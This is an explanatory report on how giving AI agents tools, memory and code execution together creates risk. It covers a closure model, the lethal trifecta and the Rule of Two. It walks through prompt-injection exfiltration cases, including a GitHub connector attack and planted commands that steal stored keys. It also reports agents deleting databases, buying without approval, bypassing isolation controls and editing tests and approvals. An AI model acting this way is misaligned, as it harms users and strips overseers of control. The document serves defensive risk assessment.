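# Assessing the risk of giving an AI agent tools, memory and code execution together

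## What it means to give an agent tools, memory and code execution

An AI agent is a large language model that acts in steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Once someone connects it to a mailbox, a file store and a machine that runs programs, it can answer a customer, move a document or install software. Each connection carries some risk, and permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination. Anyone assessing the risk therefore has to consider all of an agent's capabilities together. This requires some vocabulary, which writers in the field do not use consistently.

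### The loop and the harness

The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. It works in a loop. Suppose a user asks an office agent when a supplier's invoice is due. The harness sends the model the question and a list of tools with short descriptions. The model replies with text that names a tool, such as the mailbox search, and gives the search terms. The harness recognises this text as a tool call, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model reads them, requests the attachment, reads it and writes its answer, and the harness ends the loop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats the loop and the tool interface as essential. The system would answer once and stop if it had no loop, and the model needs tools to perceive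 or change anything beyond its own text.

So the model never touches the mailbox. It writes text, and the harness turns the text into an action. The choice of harness can greatly affect test scores. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a set of 50 programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent one task and six tasks, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the paper lists other gaps of the same kind. It also cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI in which its models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the scope of a test could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and system prompt of a released product, compared with a research set-up. The figure is the developer's own and comes from one evaluation. Even if the true effect is much smaller,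 a safety result for a model is of little use in judging an agent unless one knows which harness the model ran in.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop and counts the system prompt and tool descriptions as "scaffolding". Gertler and colleagues use one word for both, because in practice the harness keeps reassembling the scaffold during a run. One word also suits risk assessment better, since an attacker may have tampered with the text of a tool description.

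### Permissions, memory and code

A permission is something the harness or its surroundings allow the agent to do, such as reading the user's mailbox. Two mechanisms can withhold a permission. The harness has rules about which tool calls run automatically, which need the user's approval and which it refuses. There may also be a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits which files, network addresses and processes the agent's programs can access. Gertler and colleagues distinguish the two because one can fail while the other works. An agent in a sound sandbox can still wipe its own working folder if no rule requires it to ask first, and even a cautious approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

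Telling an agent in its prompt never to email files outside the company changes what the model is likely to do, but the agent still has the tool for sending email. In a loss-of-control playbook from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) cite a system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code.

An agent's configuration is the full set of permissions it holds at one time, together with the controls on them. For example, an agent might be able to read and send mail, with the user approving each outgoing message. Removing the approval step changes the configuration, even though the agent still has the same tools. Some agents can also change their own configuration by editing their harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first changes a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool write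 access, then disables the approval that governed the tool. Someone reviewing these edits one at a time might not see a loss of control.

Two kinds of permission need a closer definition. The first is persistent memory, which is anything the agent can write in one session and read in a later one. For example, an agent might note that a client wants invoices on Fridays and read the note back the following week. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the context window (the text the model reads at each step), a working scratchpad, and long-term storage such as a database. Normally, only the storage outlives the session. A document saved to a shared folder or a script kept for reuse also counts as persistent memory, even if the product has no feature called "memory".

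Code execution is the ability to write a program and run it. For example, an agent asked to turn a column of figures into a chart can write a dozen lines of Python and run them. Because a program can do anything the machine running it permits, code execution is less limited than a calendar tool, which can do only what its maker built it to do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a shell command usually carries more direct authority over files, networks and processes than a mouse click, though a click that confirms a destructive operation can be just as dangerous.

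In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) tabulated variables that affect how risky a deployment is. Under "tool use" they listed web browsing, telephone calls, robotic hardware, calls to other software, code execution and access to persistent memory. They also expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, and left the question of which combinations were worst to further research. By capabilities they meant skills of the model, such as deception or hacking, but the same question arises for combinations of permissions.

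### Capability, affordance and reach

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2023) distinguishes three things that discussions of agent risk often conflate: a system's absolute capabilities, its available affordances and its contextual capabilities. Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours the system could show given the right surroundings. Available affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that it actually has, such as an internet connection. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with those affordances. A model that is very good at browsing the web is not contextually capable of browsing if it has no connection.

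They also define reachable capabilities, which include what the system could do with affordances it does not yet have but can obtain. In their example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could use a browser to find a calculator page and get the sum right. Stix and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which an agent with access to cloud account creation and credential management can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

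It follows from the definitions that the sets nest:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

A new affordance does not change an agent's absolute capabilities, which come from training, but it can enlarge its reachable and contextual capabilities. Whoever grants permissions therefore has a great deal of control over these two sets, but none over the absolute capabilities. An agent can also become more dangerous with no change to its permissions if the operator swaps in a stronger model. A test that looks only at what an agent does with its present tools measures its contextual capabilities, but a determined attacker would try to exploit the reachable ones.

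Stix and colleagues also distinguish affordances from permissions in the narrow sense of authorisations. An agent may be able to open a social media site without being authorised to post there, or be authorised to post but unable to open the site. Posting requires both, so "permission" can cover the two together, as in the definition above. Other documents use different categories. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) classes code execution as a "capability" of the system and uses "affordances" for the system's components and design, including its tools, memory and access controls.

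### Inherited credentials

An agent often has more permissions than its operator has listed. A tool is a program that runs on some machine, under some account, with whatever passwords, access keys and network routes that account has. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls the access an agent gains this way "ambient authority".

One of Goel's scenarios is a coding agent that needs a command line to run tests. The operator has given it permission to "run commands in this project". The machine also stores access keys for other services where any command can read them, and it can make outbound connections. An attacker puts a few suggested commands into the project's documentation. The agent runs them as part of its analysis and, without any software malfunctioning, the commands read the keys and send them to an address the attacker controls.

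The extra authority can also come from outside the agent's own machine. In a second scenario, the agent is sandboxed but can trigger an automated build pipeline that runs elsewhere with the live product's credentials. In a third, a company assistant works under a company-wide account, so employees can ask it for documents they have no right to open.

Goel represents an agent as a tuple (M, T, E, P) of the model, its tools, the environment they run in, and the authority available to the agent. Separating T from P is useful because a list of tools does not show how much authority they carry. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system ends up exercising.

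Goel also ran a small test of this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (since superseded) and five tools, running each of four scenarios ten times without defences. The agent reached inherited secrets in all ten runs of one scenario, and pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs of another. In four runs out of ten, the agent used the command line for a job that needed only file tools. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these failures, so the rates don't measure how common they are in ordinary office use. They do suggest that the failure doesn't require a rare coincidence once secrets are accessible. An accurate inventory would therefore start with the machine, its stored keys and its open network routes before covering the tool list.

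### Where harm comes from

Harm from an agent can start with an outsider, the user or the model. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document for an agent that worked in a web browser, divides the risks the same way, into prompt injections, harmful tasks and model mistakes.

Outsiders can influence an agent through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in untrusted content (text or images that someone other than the user or the operator can control) as if its user had given them. This works because the harness places the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same stream of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which instructions it should follow. Gertler and colleagues mention a reported vulnerability in the coding tool Cursor, in which the software treated text from users as trusted commands, which meant that such text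 could trigger database operations the agent was allowed to perform. In Goel's experiment, the agent followed instructions planted in project files in nine runs out of ten.

A user with bad intent can ask the agent directly to do something harmful. Developers train models to refuse, and this works fairly well on openly harmful requests. OpenAI reported that a later version of Operator refused every request in its test set on illicit activities, compared with 97% for the earlier version, and also wrongly refused fewer acceptable requests. Harmful tasks are harder to catch when they are split into requests that each look harmless. The user may also be someone who has stolen an employee's account and can then use everything the agent can reach.

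The model can also do harm without an attacker or a malicious user, through an error or through a goal its developers did not want. Stix and colleagues recount how Operator, told only to find the cheapest option, made the purchase, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before such steps. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate ordinary software, consists of cases where the user means well and the hazard, such as an allergy or a clash between medicines, becomes apparent only when two innocuous facts are combined. Gertler and colleagues summarise a case closer to an unwanted goal, from OpenAI's account of its internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, in which the models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and some third-party systems. The difference matters for permissions because an error does harm through whatever the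 agent was already doing, while a system pursuing a goal may look for ways to achieve it, which makes the capabilities it can reach more important.

The source of harm also determines which permissions matter. Cutting off the agent's access to the web and the mailbox protects against injection, which needs a channel for untrusted content, but does little about a malicious user or a model that makes mistakes.

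Risk here means the likelihood and severity of each forbidden outcome, a result the assessor has listed in advance as unacceptable. Without such a list, "how risky is this agent?" has no definite answer. Likelihood and severity can vary independently. Stix and colleagues compare a system that transliterates old documents in a military archive with one inside a targeting system. A malfunction is not necessarily more likely in the targeting system, but its consequences are likely to be far worse.

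### An example assistant

In a hypothetical example, an office gives its staff an assistant with five permissions, each of which the administrator can switch on or off.

| Switch | When on, the assistant can | For instance |
|---|---|---|
| W | read web pages and incoming mail | open a supplier's price list |
| P | read private files | look up a clause in a contract |
| S | send messages outside | email a quotation to a customer |
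| M | keep persistent memory | note how a client likes to be addressed |
| X | run code on a networked machine | draw a chart from pasted figures |

W is the ordinary way in for untrusted content. The first forbidden outcome on the administrator's list is private data leaving the organisation.

The case rests on two assumptions. The first is that private files can be reached only through P, so the machine used for X holds no copies of them and no credentials for the file store. Real offices often don't meet this condition, for the reasons Goel describes, and an assessor would have to check it before relying on it. The second is that code run under X can reach the internet, so turning off S alone does not close every route out. Memory and code can also widen what the remaining switches allow in other ways.

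Five on/off switches give 2⁵ = 32 configurations if the controls on them stay fixed. One has everything off and amounts to a plain chatbot. Five have one permission on, ten have two, ten have three, five have four, and one has all five. If the administrator adds a third position to S, "send only after the user approves", the count rises to 3 × 2⁴ = 48. An agent with twenty on/off permissions would have 1,048,576 configurations.

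## How permissions that are safe alone become unsafe together

An assessor could check the example assistant's 32 configurations by hand, but not the roughly one million that twenty permissions allow. The assessor could more practically write down what each group of permissions makes possible, then calculate from this which configurations can reach a forbidden outcome. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) provides a simple model for doing so.

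The idea behind the model is older than AI agents. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, trace it to McCullough's proof that two systems can each satisfy a security property called non-interference but violate it once connected. Non-interference means, roughly, that secret inputs don't affect what outsiders can observe. Researchers later looked for similar problems on Android phones, where an app that can read private data may pass it to one that can use the network. One study covered 13 million pairs of apps. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and presents his contribution as applying it to AI agents.

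### Points, rules and closure

In Spera's model, points represent permissions and whatever they can bring about, including the forbidden outcomes. Each rule is an arrow from one or more points to something they make possible together, and it applies only when all its starting points are present. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. In an ordinary directed graph, each arrow starts from only one point.

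The closure of a set of permissions is everything the agent can reach from it. To calculate it, start with the permissions themselves. Find every rule whose conditions are all in the set, and add the results of those rules. The new points may satisfy the conditions of further rules, so repeat the step until it adds nothing. For a starting set A:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with the results of every rule whose conditions all lie in Cᵢ

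The last set in this sequence is the closure, cl(A). The process always ends, because every step except the last adds at least one point and the number of points is finite.

A computer can do this calculation quickly. It counts how many of each rule's conditions are still unmet, lowers the count when one is met, and adds the rule's results when the count reaches zero. With n points, m rules and at most k conditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language of if-then rules from database research. Existing Datalog methods can therefore do the calculation and report which permissions led to a given result.

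A configuration counts as safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome. This is a narrow sense of "safe", since it covers only the rules and forbidden outcomes that someone has written down.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's central result is that two safe sets of permissions can form an unsafe set when combined. The proof needs only three points, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule:

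u₁, u₂ → f

An agent with only u₁ cannot use the rule because it lacks u₂, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}. This set does not contain f, so {u₁} is safe, and {u₂} is safe for the same reason. With both permissions the rule applies, so cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, and the combined set is unsafe. For example, u₁ could be permission to open a confidential file, u₂ permission to upload files to a public website, and f the publication of that file.

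Two sets of permissions that are safe alone can become unsafe together only if some rule has more than one condition. If every rule had only one, any unsafe outcome of the combined permissions would trace back, rule by rule, to a single starting permission. The original set containing that permission would therefore have been unsafe already. A diagram that has only arrows from one tool to another cannot represent this problem unless it includes an extra node for the combination.

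Approving tools one at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent with several of them is safe. The proof shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is. Wang and colleagues use it only to establish that possibility, and they measure the frequency separately.

### Minimal unsafe sets

In this model, removing permissions from a safe configuration never makes it unsafe. Suppose A is safe and B is a subset of A. Every rule that applies when starting from B also applies when starting from A, so cl(B) ⊆ cl(A). Because A is safe, cl(A) contains no forbidden outcome, so neither does cl(B). Equivalently, adding permissions to an unsafe configuration never makes it safe.

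This allows a much shorter description of the danger. An assessor can start with any unsafe configuration and remove permissions one by one, as long as the remaining set is still unsafe. Once removing any other permission would make the set safe, what remains is a minimal unsafe set. A configuration is therefore unsafe exactly when it contains at least one minimal unsafe set. An assessor with the full list of these sets can check any proposed configuration by looking for them inside it.

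The list also determines whether separate approval is enough. If a minimal unsafe set has two or more members, it can be split into two smaller sets that are each safe but unsafe together. If every minimal unsafe set has just one member, combining safe sets is always safe, because no safe set contains any of those permissions. In the follow-up, Spera writes that any system with joint rules will have safe sets that are unsafe together. This is slightly too strong, because a joint rule may not lead to anything forbidden.

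### The example assistant's three unsafe sets

The administrator of the example assistant has already forbidden leaks of private data. The administrator also forbids a second outcome, in which an outsider's instruction keeps causing code to run in later sessions. This would let an attacker continue long after the user has closed the original web page or email. The administrator considers only attacks by outsiders for now, and writes five rules.

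| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| S → way out | A message can carry data outside the organisation |
| X → way out | Code on a networked machine can send data to the internet |
| W, P, way out → leak | Text in a web page or email can tell the assistant to read a private file and send it away |
| W, M → saved instruction | Such text can also tell the assistant to store an instruction, which it reads back in later sessions |
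| saved instruction, X → recurring code | The stored instruction can tell the assistant to run a program each time |

The rules depend on three assumptions. As before, the assistant can reach private files only through P. An outsider's text can enter only through W. The office wipes the machine used for X after every session, so nothing there survives unless M stores it.

In the configuration {W, P, X}, X provides a way out in the first step. All three conditions for a leak are then present, so the second step adds the leak. The configuration is unsafe even though S, the permission most obviously connected to leaks, is off. It is a minimal unsafe set because removing any one of the three permissions prevents the leak. Without W the outsider cannot give the assistant instructions, without P there is nothing private to send, and without X there is no way to send it.

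The same calculation finds two others, {W, P, S} and {W, M, X}. The set {W, P, S} matches a well-known rule of thumb, the lethal trifecta. No single permission or pair is unsafe, so an administrator who checked all five permissions and all ten pairs would find nothing wrong.

To count the unsafe configurations, note that all three sets contain W. The 16 configurations without W are therefore safe. The other 16 divide as follows:

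- With X on, a configuration is unsafe if P or M is on. This holds for six of the eight settings of P, S and M.
- With X off, a configuration is unsafe only if P and S are both on. M can be on or off, which gives two.

Of the 32 configurations, 8 are unsafe. They are the three minimal sets, the four larger sets {W, P, S, M}, {W, P, S, X}, {W, P, M, X} and {W, S, M, X}, and the configuration with all five permissions. The only safe configuration with four permissions is the one without W.

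### Mistakes in Spera's paper

The results so far are correct, but some of Spera's other claims are not. One concerns the closure gain, which is the number of points that a set of new permissions adds to the closure. For an agent that already holds A, the gain from adding B is:

g(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|

Spera claims that g is submodular, meaning that a new permission never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. His own three-point example contradicts this. For an agent with no permissions, u₁ alone adds one point (itself), and so does u₂. Together they add three, because f also becomes reachable. So u₂ adds one point to an empty set but two to a set that already contains u₁.

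Diminishing returns would be nearly the opposite of the paper's central result, which depends on permissions enabling more together than they do separately. The proof cites a textbook theorem about rank functions, but the size of a closure is not a rank function.

The mistake matters in practice because Spera uses submodularity to justify a greedy method of choosing permissions, which at each step takes the one with the largest immediate gain. He claims that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose an agent can receive two new permissions. Two of the candidates, p and q, each unlock one further point. Two others, u₁ and u₂, unlock a hundred further points, but only if the agent has both. The greedy method picks p and q, for a gain of 4 counting the permissions themselves, whereas u₁ and u₂ would have gained 102. An assessor who looked for dangerous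 permissions by ranking them individually would also overlook u₁ and u₂.

Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. Such problems have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists think none exists. But Spera's own closure algorithm solves this one quickly. A set is minimal unsafe if its closure contains a forbidden outcome and removing any one member leaves a set whose closure doesn't. Smaller subsets don't need checking, because each lies inside one of the sets already checked, and every subset of a safe set is safe. A set with b members therefore takes b + 1 closures, or four for {W, P, X}.

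The claim could be true only if every problem in coNP had a fast solution. Spera's proof starts from another problem he takes to be hard, which is recognising a minimal set with at least one member from every group in a collection. But this is just as easy to check by removing members one at a time. Spera's follow-up repeats the claim, even though it defines minimal sets by single removals.

Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take a lot of computation because there may be so many. Suppose an attack has ten stages and the agent has three interchangeable permissions for each. Every choice of one permission per stage is a minimal unsafe set, so 30 permissions produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them. Even then, deciding on one proposed configuration requires computing only one closure, without listing the sets.

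The three-point example also refutes a lemma behind Spera's "safe audit surface", a list meant to show auditors what an agent could safely acquire next. According to the lemma, every safe next permission would supply the last missing condition of some rule. In the example, an agent with no permissions can safely add either u₁ or u₂, but neither would supply the last missing condition, because the only rule is missing two. An auditor who checked only rules with one condition missing would also get no warning of a forbidden outcome two permissions away.

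### What the rules leave out

A closure calculation finds only the dangers that someone has written into the rules. The example assistant's rule for leaks requires W, because the administrator was thinking about outsiders. But a dishonest employee could have the assistant send a private file to a competitor without any planted text, and the assistant could also send one by mistake. To cover these cases, the administrator would change the rule to "P, way out → leak". The minimal unsafe sets are then {P, S}, {P, X} and {W, M, X}. P together with S or X accounts for 12 configurations, and {W, M, X} adds two more in which P is off, so 14 of the 32 are now unsafe instead of 8, although the assistant and its switches have not changed.

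The rules are also all or nothing. Suppose the administrator requires users to approve each outgoing message. This will stop some leaks, but probably not all, since people sometimes approve things without reading them. The administrator must either keep the rule "S → way out", which ignores the benefit of approval, or delete it, which assumes approval stops every leak. The model can't represent a permission that reduces risk either, because adding a point never removes another.

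Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, describe risk in terms of probabilities instead. They consider a path, or sequence of steps, and define its risk r as:

r = a × q

Here a is the probability that the agent follows the path in a given situation, and q is the probability that harm results if it does. A closure calculation shows only whether harm is possible. The risk could still be close to zero if the model nearly always refuses.

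However, the risks of many unlikely paths can add up. For N paths with average risk r, Xie and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one causes harm as 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. A hundred paths with a risk of 0.1% each would give about 9.5%. The formula treats the paths as independent, which is doubtful when the same model decides whether to follow each one. Xie and colleagues offer it only as a rough way of accounting for risk.

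### How common the problem is

Joint rules matter more when agents often depend on several tools at once. Spera examined 900 trajectories (records of the tool calls in a task) from two public benchmarks and found at least one such dependency in 383 of them, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

The TaskBench labels came from the dataset's own diagrams of how tools depend on one another. For ToolBench, Spera used an automated rule to infer the dependencies. Two people also labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Their agreement does not show how often the rule was right, and Spera accepts that the rule may have counted too many or too few. He planned to repeat the analysis on two further datasets but had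 not yet done so. Independent replication would be valuable, particularly since Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the methods. The follow-up also attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecoms deployment, which conflicts with the original description.

A joint dependency is not necessarily harmful. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, the agent needs the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search to find the best price. The 42.6% therefore measures how often tools depend on each other in two benchmarks, not how often combining them is dangerous.

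Wang and colleagues looked for dangerous combinations of agent skills, which are packages of instructions, often with scripts, that users install to give an agent new abilities. They downloaded 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub and used text matching to label each one with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They then defined ten forbidden patterns, such as file reading together with outbound network access. Some of these patterns are redundant. For example, one requires credential access, file reading and outbound network access, but any skills that match it also match the shorter pattern. Removing the redundant patterns did not change the number of flagged pairs.

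Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a pattern on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 possible pairs, and 47,075 of these (22.25%) matched a pattern once Wang and colleagues pooled the two skills' capabilities.

Most of the matches were false alarms. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 of them, 20 for each pattern. Two language models assessed each match, and a human reviewer made the final decision. After adjusting for how common each pattern was, they estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). For the most common pattern, file reading with network access, only 2 of the 20 sampled matches were real risks. The share of risky pairs is harder to estimate because one pair can match several patterns. They project about 4%, and no more than about 7% if the 18.2% estimate is accurate.

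Even 4% would amount to more than 8,000 pairs in one registry, all of which would pass a check of individual skills. But the text matching was crude. On a sample of 50 skills, its labels agreed only slightly with a language model's, so it may have missed dangerous pairs as well as flagging harmless ones. The problem also appears outside static analysis. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that some pairs of unmodified public skills produced harmful outcomes together, even though each skill had passed security vetting.

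### Whether the model acts on the combination

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use a dangerous combination. They installed pairs of skills that together let an agent download, save and run a program, and then asked the agent to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the commands to download and run the program in all nine trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the ninth.

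These trials could not show whether the skills had influenced the models, so Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed the installed skills. They tested six models from other developers, three times under each condition. The models complied in 17 of 18 attempts with no skills installed, 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The dangerous pair did not make the models more willing to comply. The researchers recorded only the models' replies and gave them no working tools. In a real deployment, the installed skills would still affect what a willing model could do.

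In three tests run in simulated environments, Xie and colleagues found a much larger effect from combining skills. The capability-flow test had 150 cases, each pairing a skill that finds a target with one that acts on it. For example, one skill might list files and the other change who can open them. The requests were worded as ordinary tasks and did not tell the agent to chain the skills harmfully. In the trust-transfer test, the agent was offered a harmful skill to install, either directly or after a security-review skill had endorsed it. In the approval test, the agent had to decide on risky requests, with or without another skill's assessment, which stopped short of authorising them.

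| Test | Models | Mean harm rate without the combination | Mean harm rate with it | Lowest and highest with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 9 | 0% with the finding skill, 1.4% with the acting skill | 33.6% | 0% (Claude Opus 4.5), 91.5% (DeepSeek-V4) |
| Trust transfer | 5 | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2% (Claude Opus 4.6), 100% (Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Risky approvals | 10 | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3% (GPT-5.4), 88.4% (Kimi-K2) |

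The averages hide large differences between models. In the capability-flow test, Opus 4.6 caused harm in 1.3% of trials with both skills and 1.7% with the acting skill alone. Newer models were not always safer, since GPT-5.5 caused harm in 48.1% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 4.4%. The low rates for single skills are partly a result of the scoring, which counted a trial as harmful only if one skill found a target and the other acted on it. This is hard to achieve when one skill is missing. The ratio between 1.4% and 33.6% therefore means little, but the comparison does confirm that many models will connect two skills unprompted.

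The evidence from the approval test is weaker. Giving the agent a description of a related task, without a second skill, raised the average rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. On a subset of 52 cases, the rate was 35.1% with such a description and 18.4% when another skill supplied plain findings. Much of the increase may therefore come from additional context of any kind.

Trust transfer had the strongest effect, and it shows a limit of the closure model. An endorsement from another skill changed how the agent judged the request to install the harmful skill. The agent could install that skill with or without the endorsement, so its reach was the same and a closure calculation would give the same answer in both conditions. Only a test of the agent's behaviour would reveal the difference.

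## Two rules of thumb: the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A closure calculation requires someone to write out rules for a particular agent, and few people who connect an assistant to their mailbox will do that. Two rules of thumb are much quicker to check. Each lists three properties that an agent shouldn't have all at once.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", published his rule in June 2025. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warns against combining these properties:

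- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data"

An attack on GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects, shows why theft needs all three. It appears in Willison's collection of such cases, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*. In May 2025 the researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner examined GitHub's official connector, which lets an agent read and change a user's projects. They posted a request on a public project, as any stranger could, saying that its author deserved to be better known and asking for a page that listed all the author's other projects. When the user told the agent to look at the open requests, it read the planted one, looked through the user's private projects and listed their names in a proposed change to the public project, where anyone could read them.

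If the agent had read only requests from the user's colleagues, the attacker could not have given it instructions. If it had had access only to public projects, it would have had no secrets to reveal. If it had been unable to write to the public site, the names would have stayed in the user's session. A single connector provided all three properties, so an assessor who counted tools would have found only one tool.

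The way data can leave is often the hardest property to recognise. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image, because the stolen text can be part of the address. In another of his examples, an attacker files a support ticket asking the agent to copy secret access tokens from a database into the ticket, where the attacker can read them. The agent leaks the tokens without sending a message, and making its database connector read-only prevents this.

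This affects the example assistant too. Its rules count W, the permission to read web pages and incoming mail, only as an input, but fetching a page also sends a request to whoever runs the site. If the assistant can fetch any address, W and P are enough for a leak, and 10 of the 32 configurations are unsafe instead of 8. The administrator therefore has to restrict which addresses the assistant can fetch, and such restrictions can have gaps. Anthropic let its Claude chat assistant open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with instructions for the assistant to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. According to Willison's account of July 2026, Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on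 fetched pages.

Willison still thinks the ability to send data out is the easiest property to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests, but it doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model. Willison prefers such fixed limits to filters meant to recognise attacks. He thinks a filter that stops 99% of attacks still fails, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

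### The Rule of Two

An attacker can use planted instructions to do harm without stealing anything. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and can edit the customer database, but cannot send data outside the company. It passes Willison's test, yet an attacker could still email it an instruction to delete every record.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers this case. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser, under which code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version uses these properties:

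- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Under the Rule of Two, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session, "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". A new session starts with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

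"Change state" means to alter something, such as a database record or a setting. Meta added this to Willison's third condition, so its rule covers sabotage and unwanted purchases as well as theft. Meta also widened his first condition from private data to include sensitive systems, such as the settings of a live product. The agent that can edit the customer database has all three of Meta's properties, so it would need supervision.

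Meta's own example is Email-Bot, an assistant that summarises new mail, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam email with an instruction to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them. The bot reads spam [A], can open the inbox [B] and can send mail [C], so the attack can succeed. Meta describes a way to remove each property:

- Without A, the bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the attacker's text never reaches the model.
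- Without B, the bot has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- Without C, the bot can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

A bot with no access to the real inbox can't manage it, and one that ignores strangers will miss a new customer's first enquiry. Restricting outgoing mail limits the bot least, which agrees with Willison's advice. But the bot still has its sending tool, and Meta counts C as removed only because a control restricts that tool. The protection therefore depends on how well the recipient list is chosen or how well a person checks the drafts.

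Meta also allows an agent to switch properties during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web with A and C, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An attacker's text might still be in the context window, but the agent could no longer send anything out. This loss must be permanent, since restoring communication later would complete the attack.

### Both rules on the example assistant

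The example assistant has three minimal unsafe sets: {W, P, S}, {W, P, X} and {W, M, X}. Both rules flag {W, P, S}, in which each member supplies one property.

For {W, P, X}, the result under the trifecta depends on whether the assessor realises that code on a networked machine can communicate. Someone who thinks of X as a way to draw charts could easily miss this. With the Rule of Two, the assessor has a second chance to notice the danger, because code that edits or deletes files also changes state.

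The set {W, M, X} lacks P, so it passes the trifecta test unless the assessor counts the contents of memory as private data. Willison did count them in the Claude case, but the forbidden outcome here is recurring code rather than theft. Under the Rule of Two, W supplies A and X supplies C. Whether the set also has B depends on the machine that runs the code. Since the office wipes that machine after each session and keeps nothing private on it, an assessor might reasonably call it non-sensitive and approve the configuration. That judgement is much harder to defend if the machine can connect to other office systems.

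Under the administrator's rules, {W, P, M} is safe because it offers no way to send data out. It has A and B, and it also has C if writing to memory counts as changing state. Meta's wording leaves this open. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, offers a guess that C does not cover an agent's internal state, but says that covering it would be crucial for agents with persistent notes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) lists writing to persistent memory among the external actions in its version of the trifecta.

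These choices greatly affect the results across all 32 configurations:

| How the assessor applies the rule | Configurations flagged | Unsafe ones missed, out of 8 | Safe ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifecta, only S counts as communication | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Trifecta, S and X count as communication | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Rule of Two, machine not sensitive, memory not state | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Rule of Two, machine not sensitive, memory is state | 7 | 2 | 1 |
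| Rule of Two, machine sensitive, memory not state | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Rule of Two, machine sensitive, memory is state | 11 | 0 | 3 |

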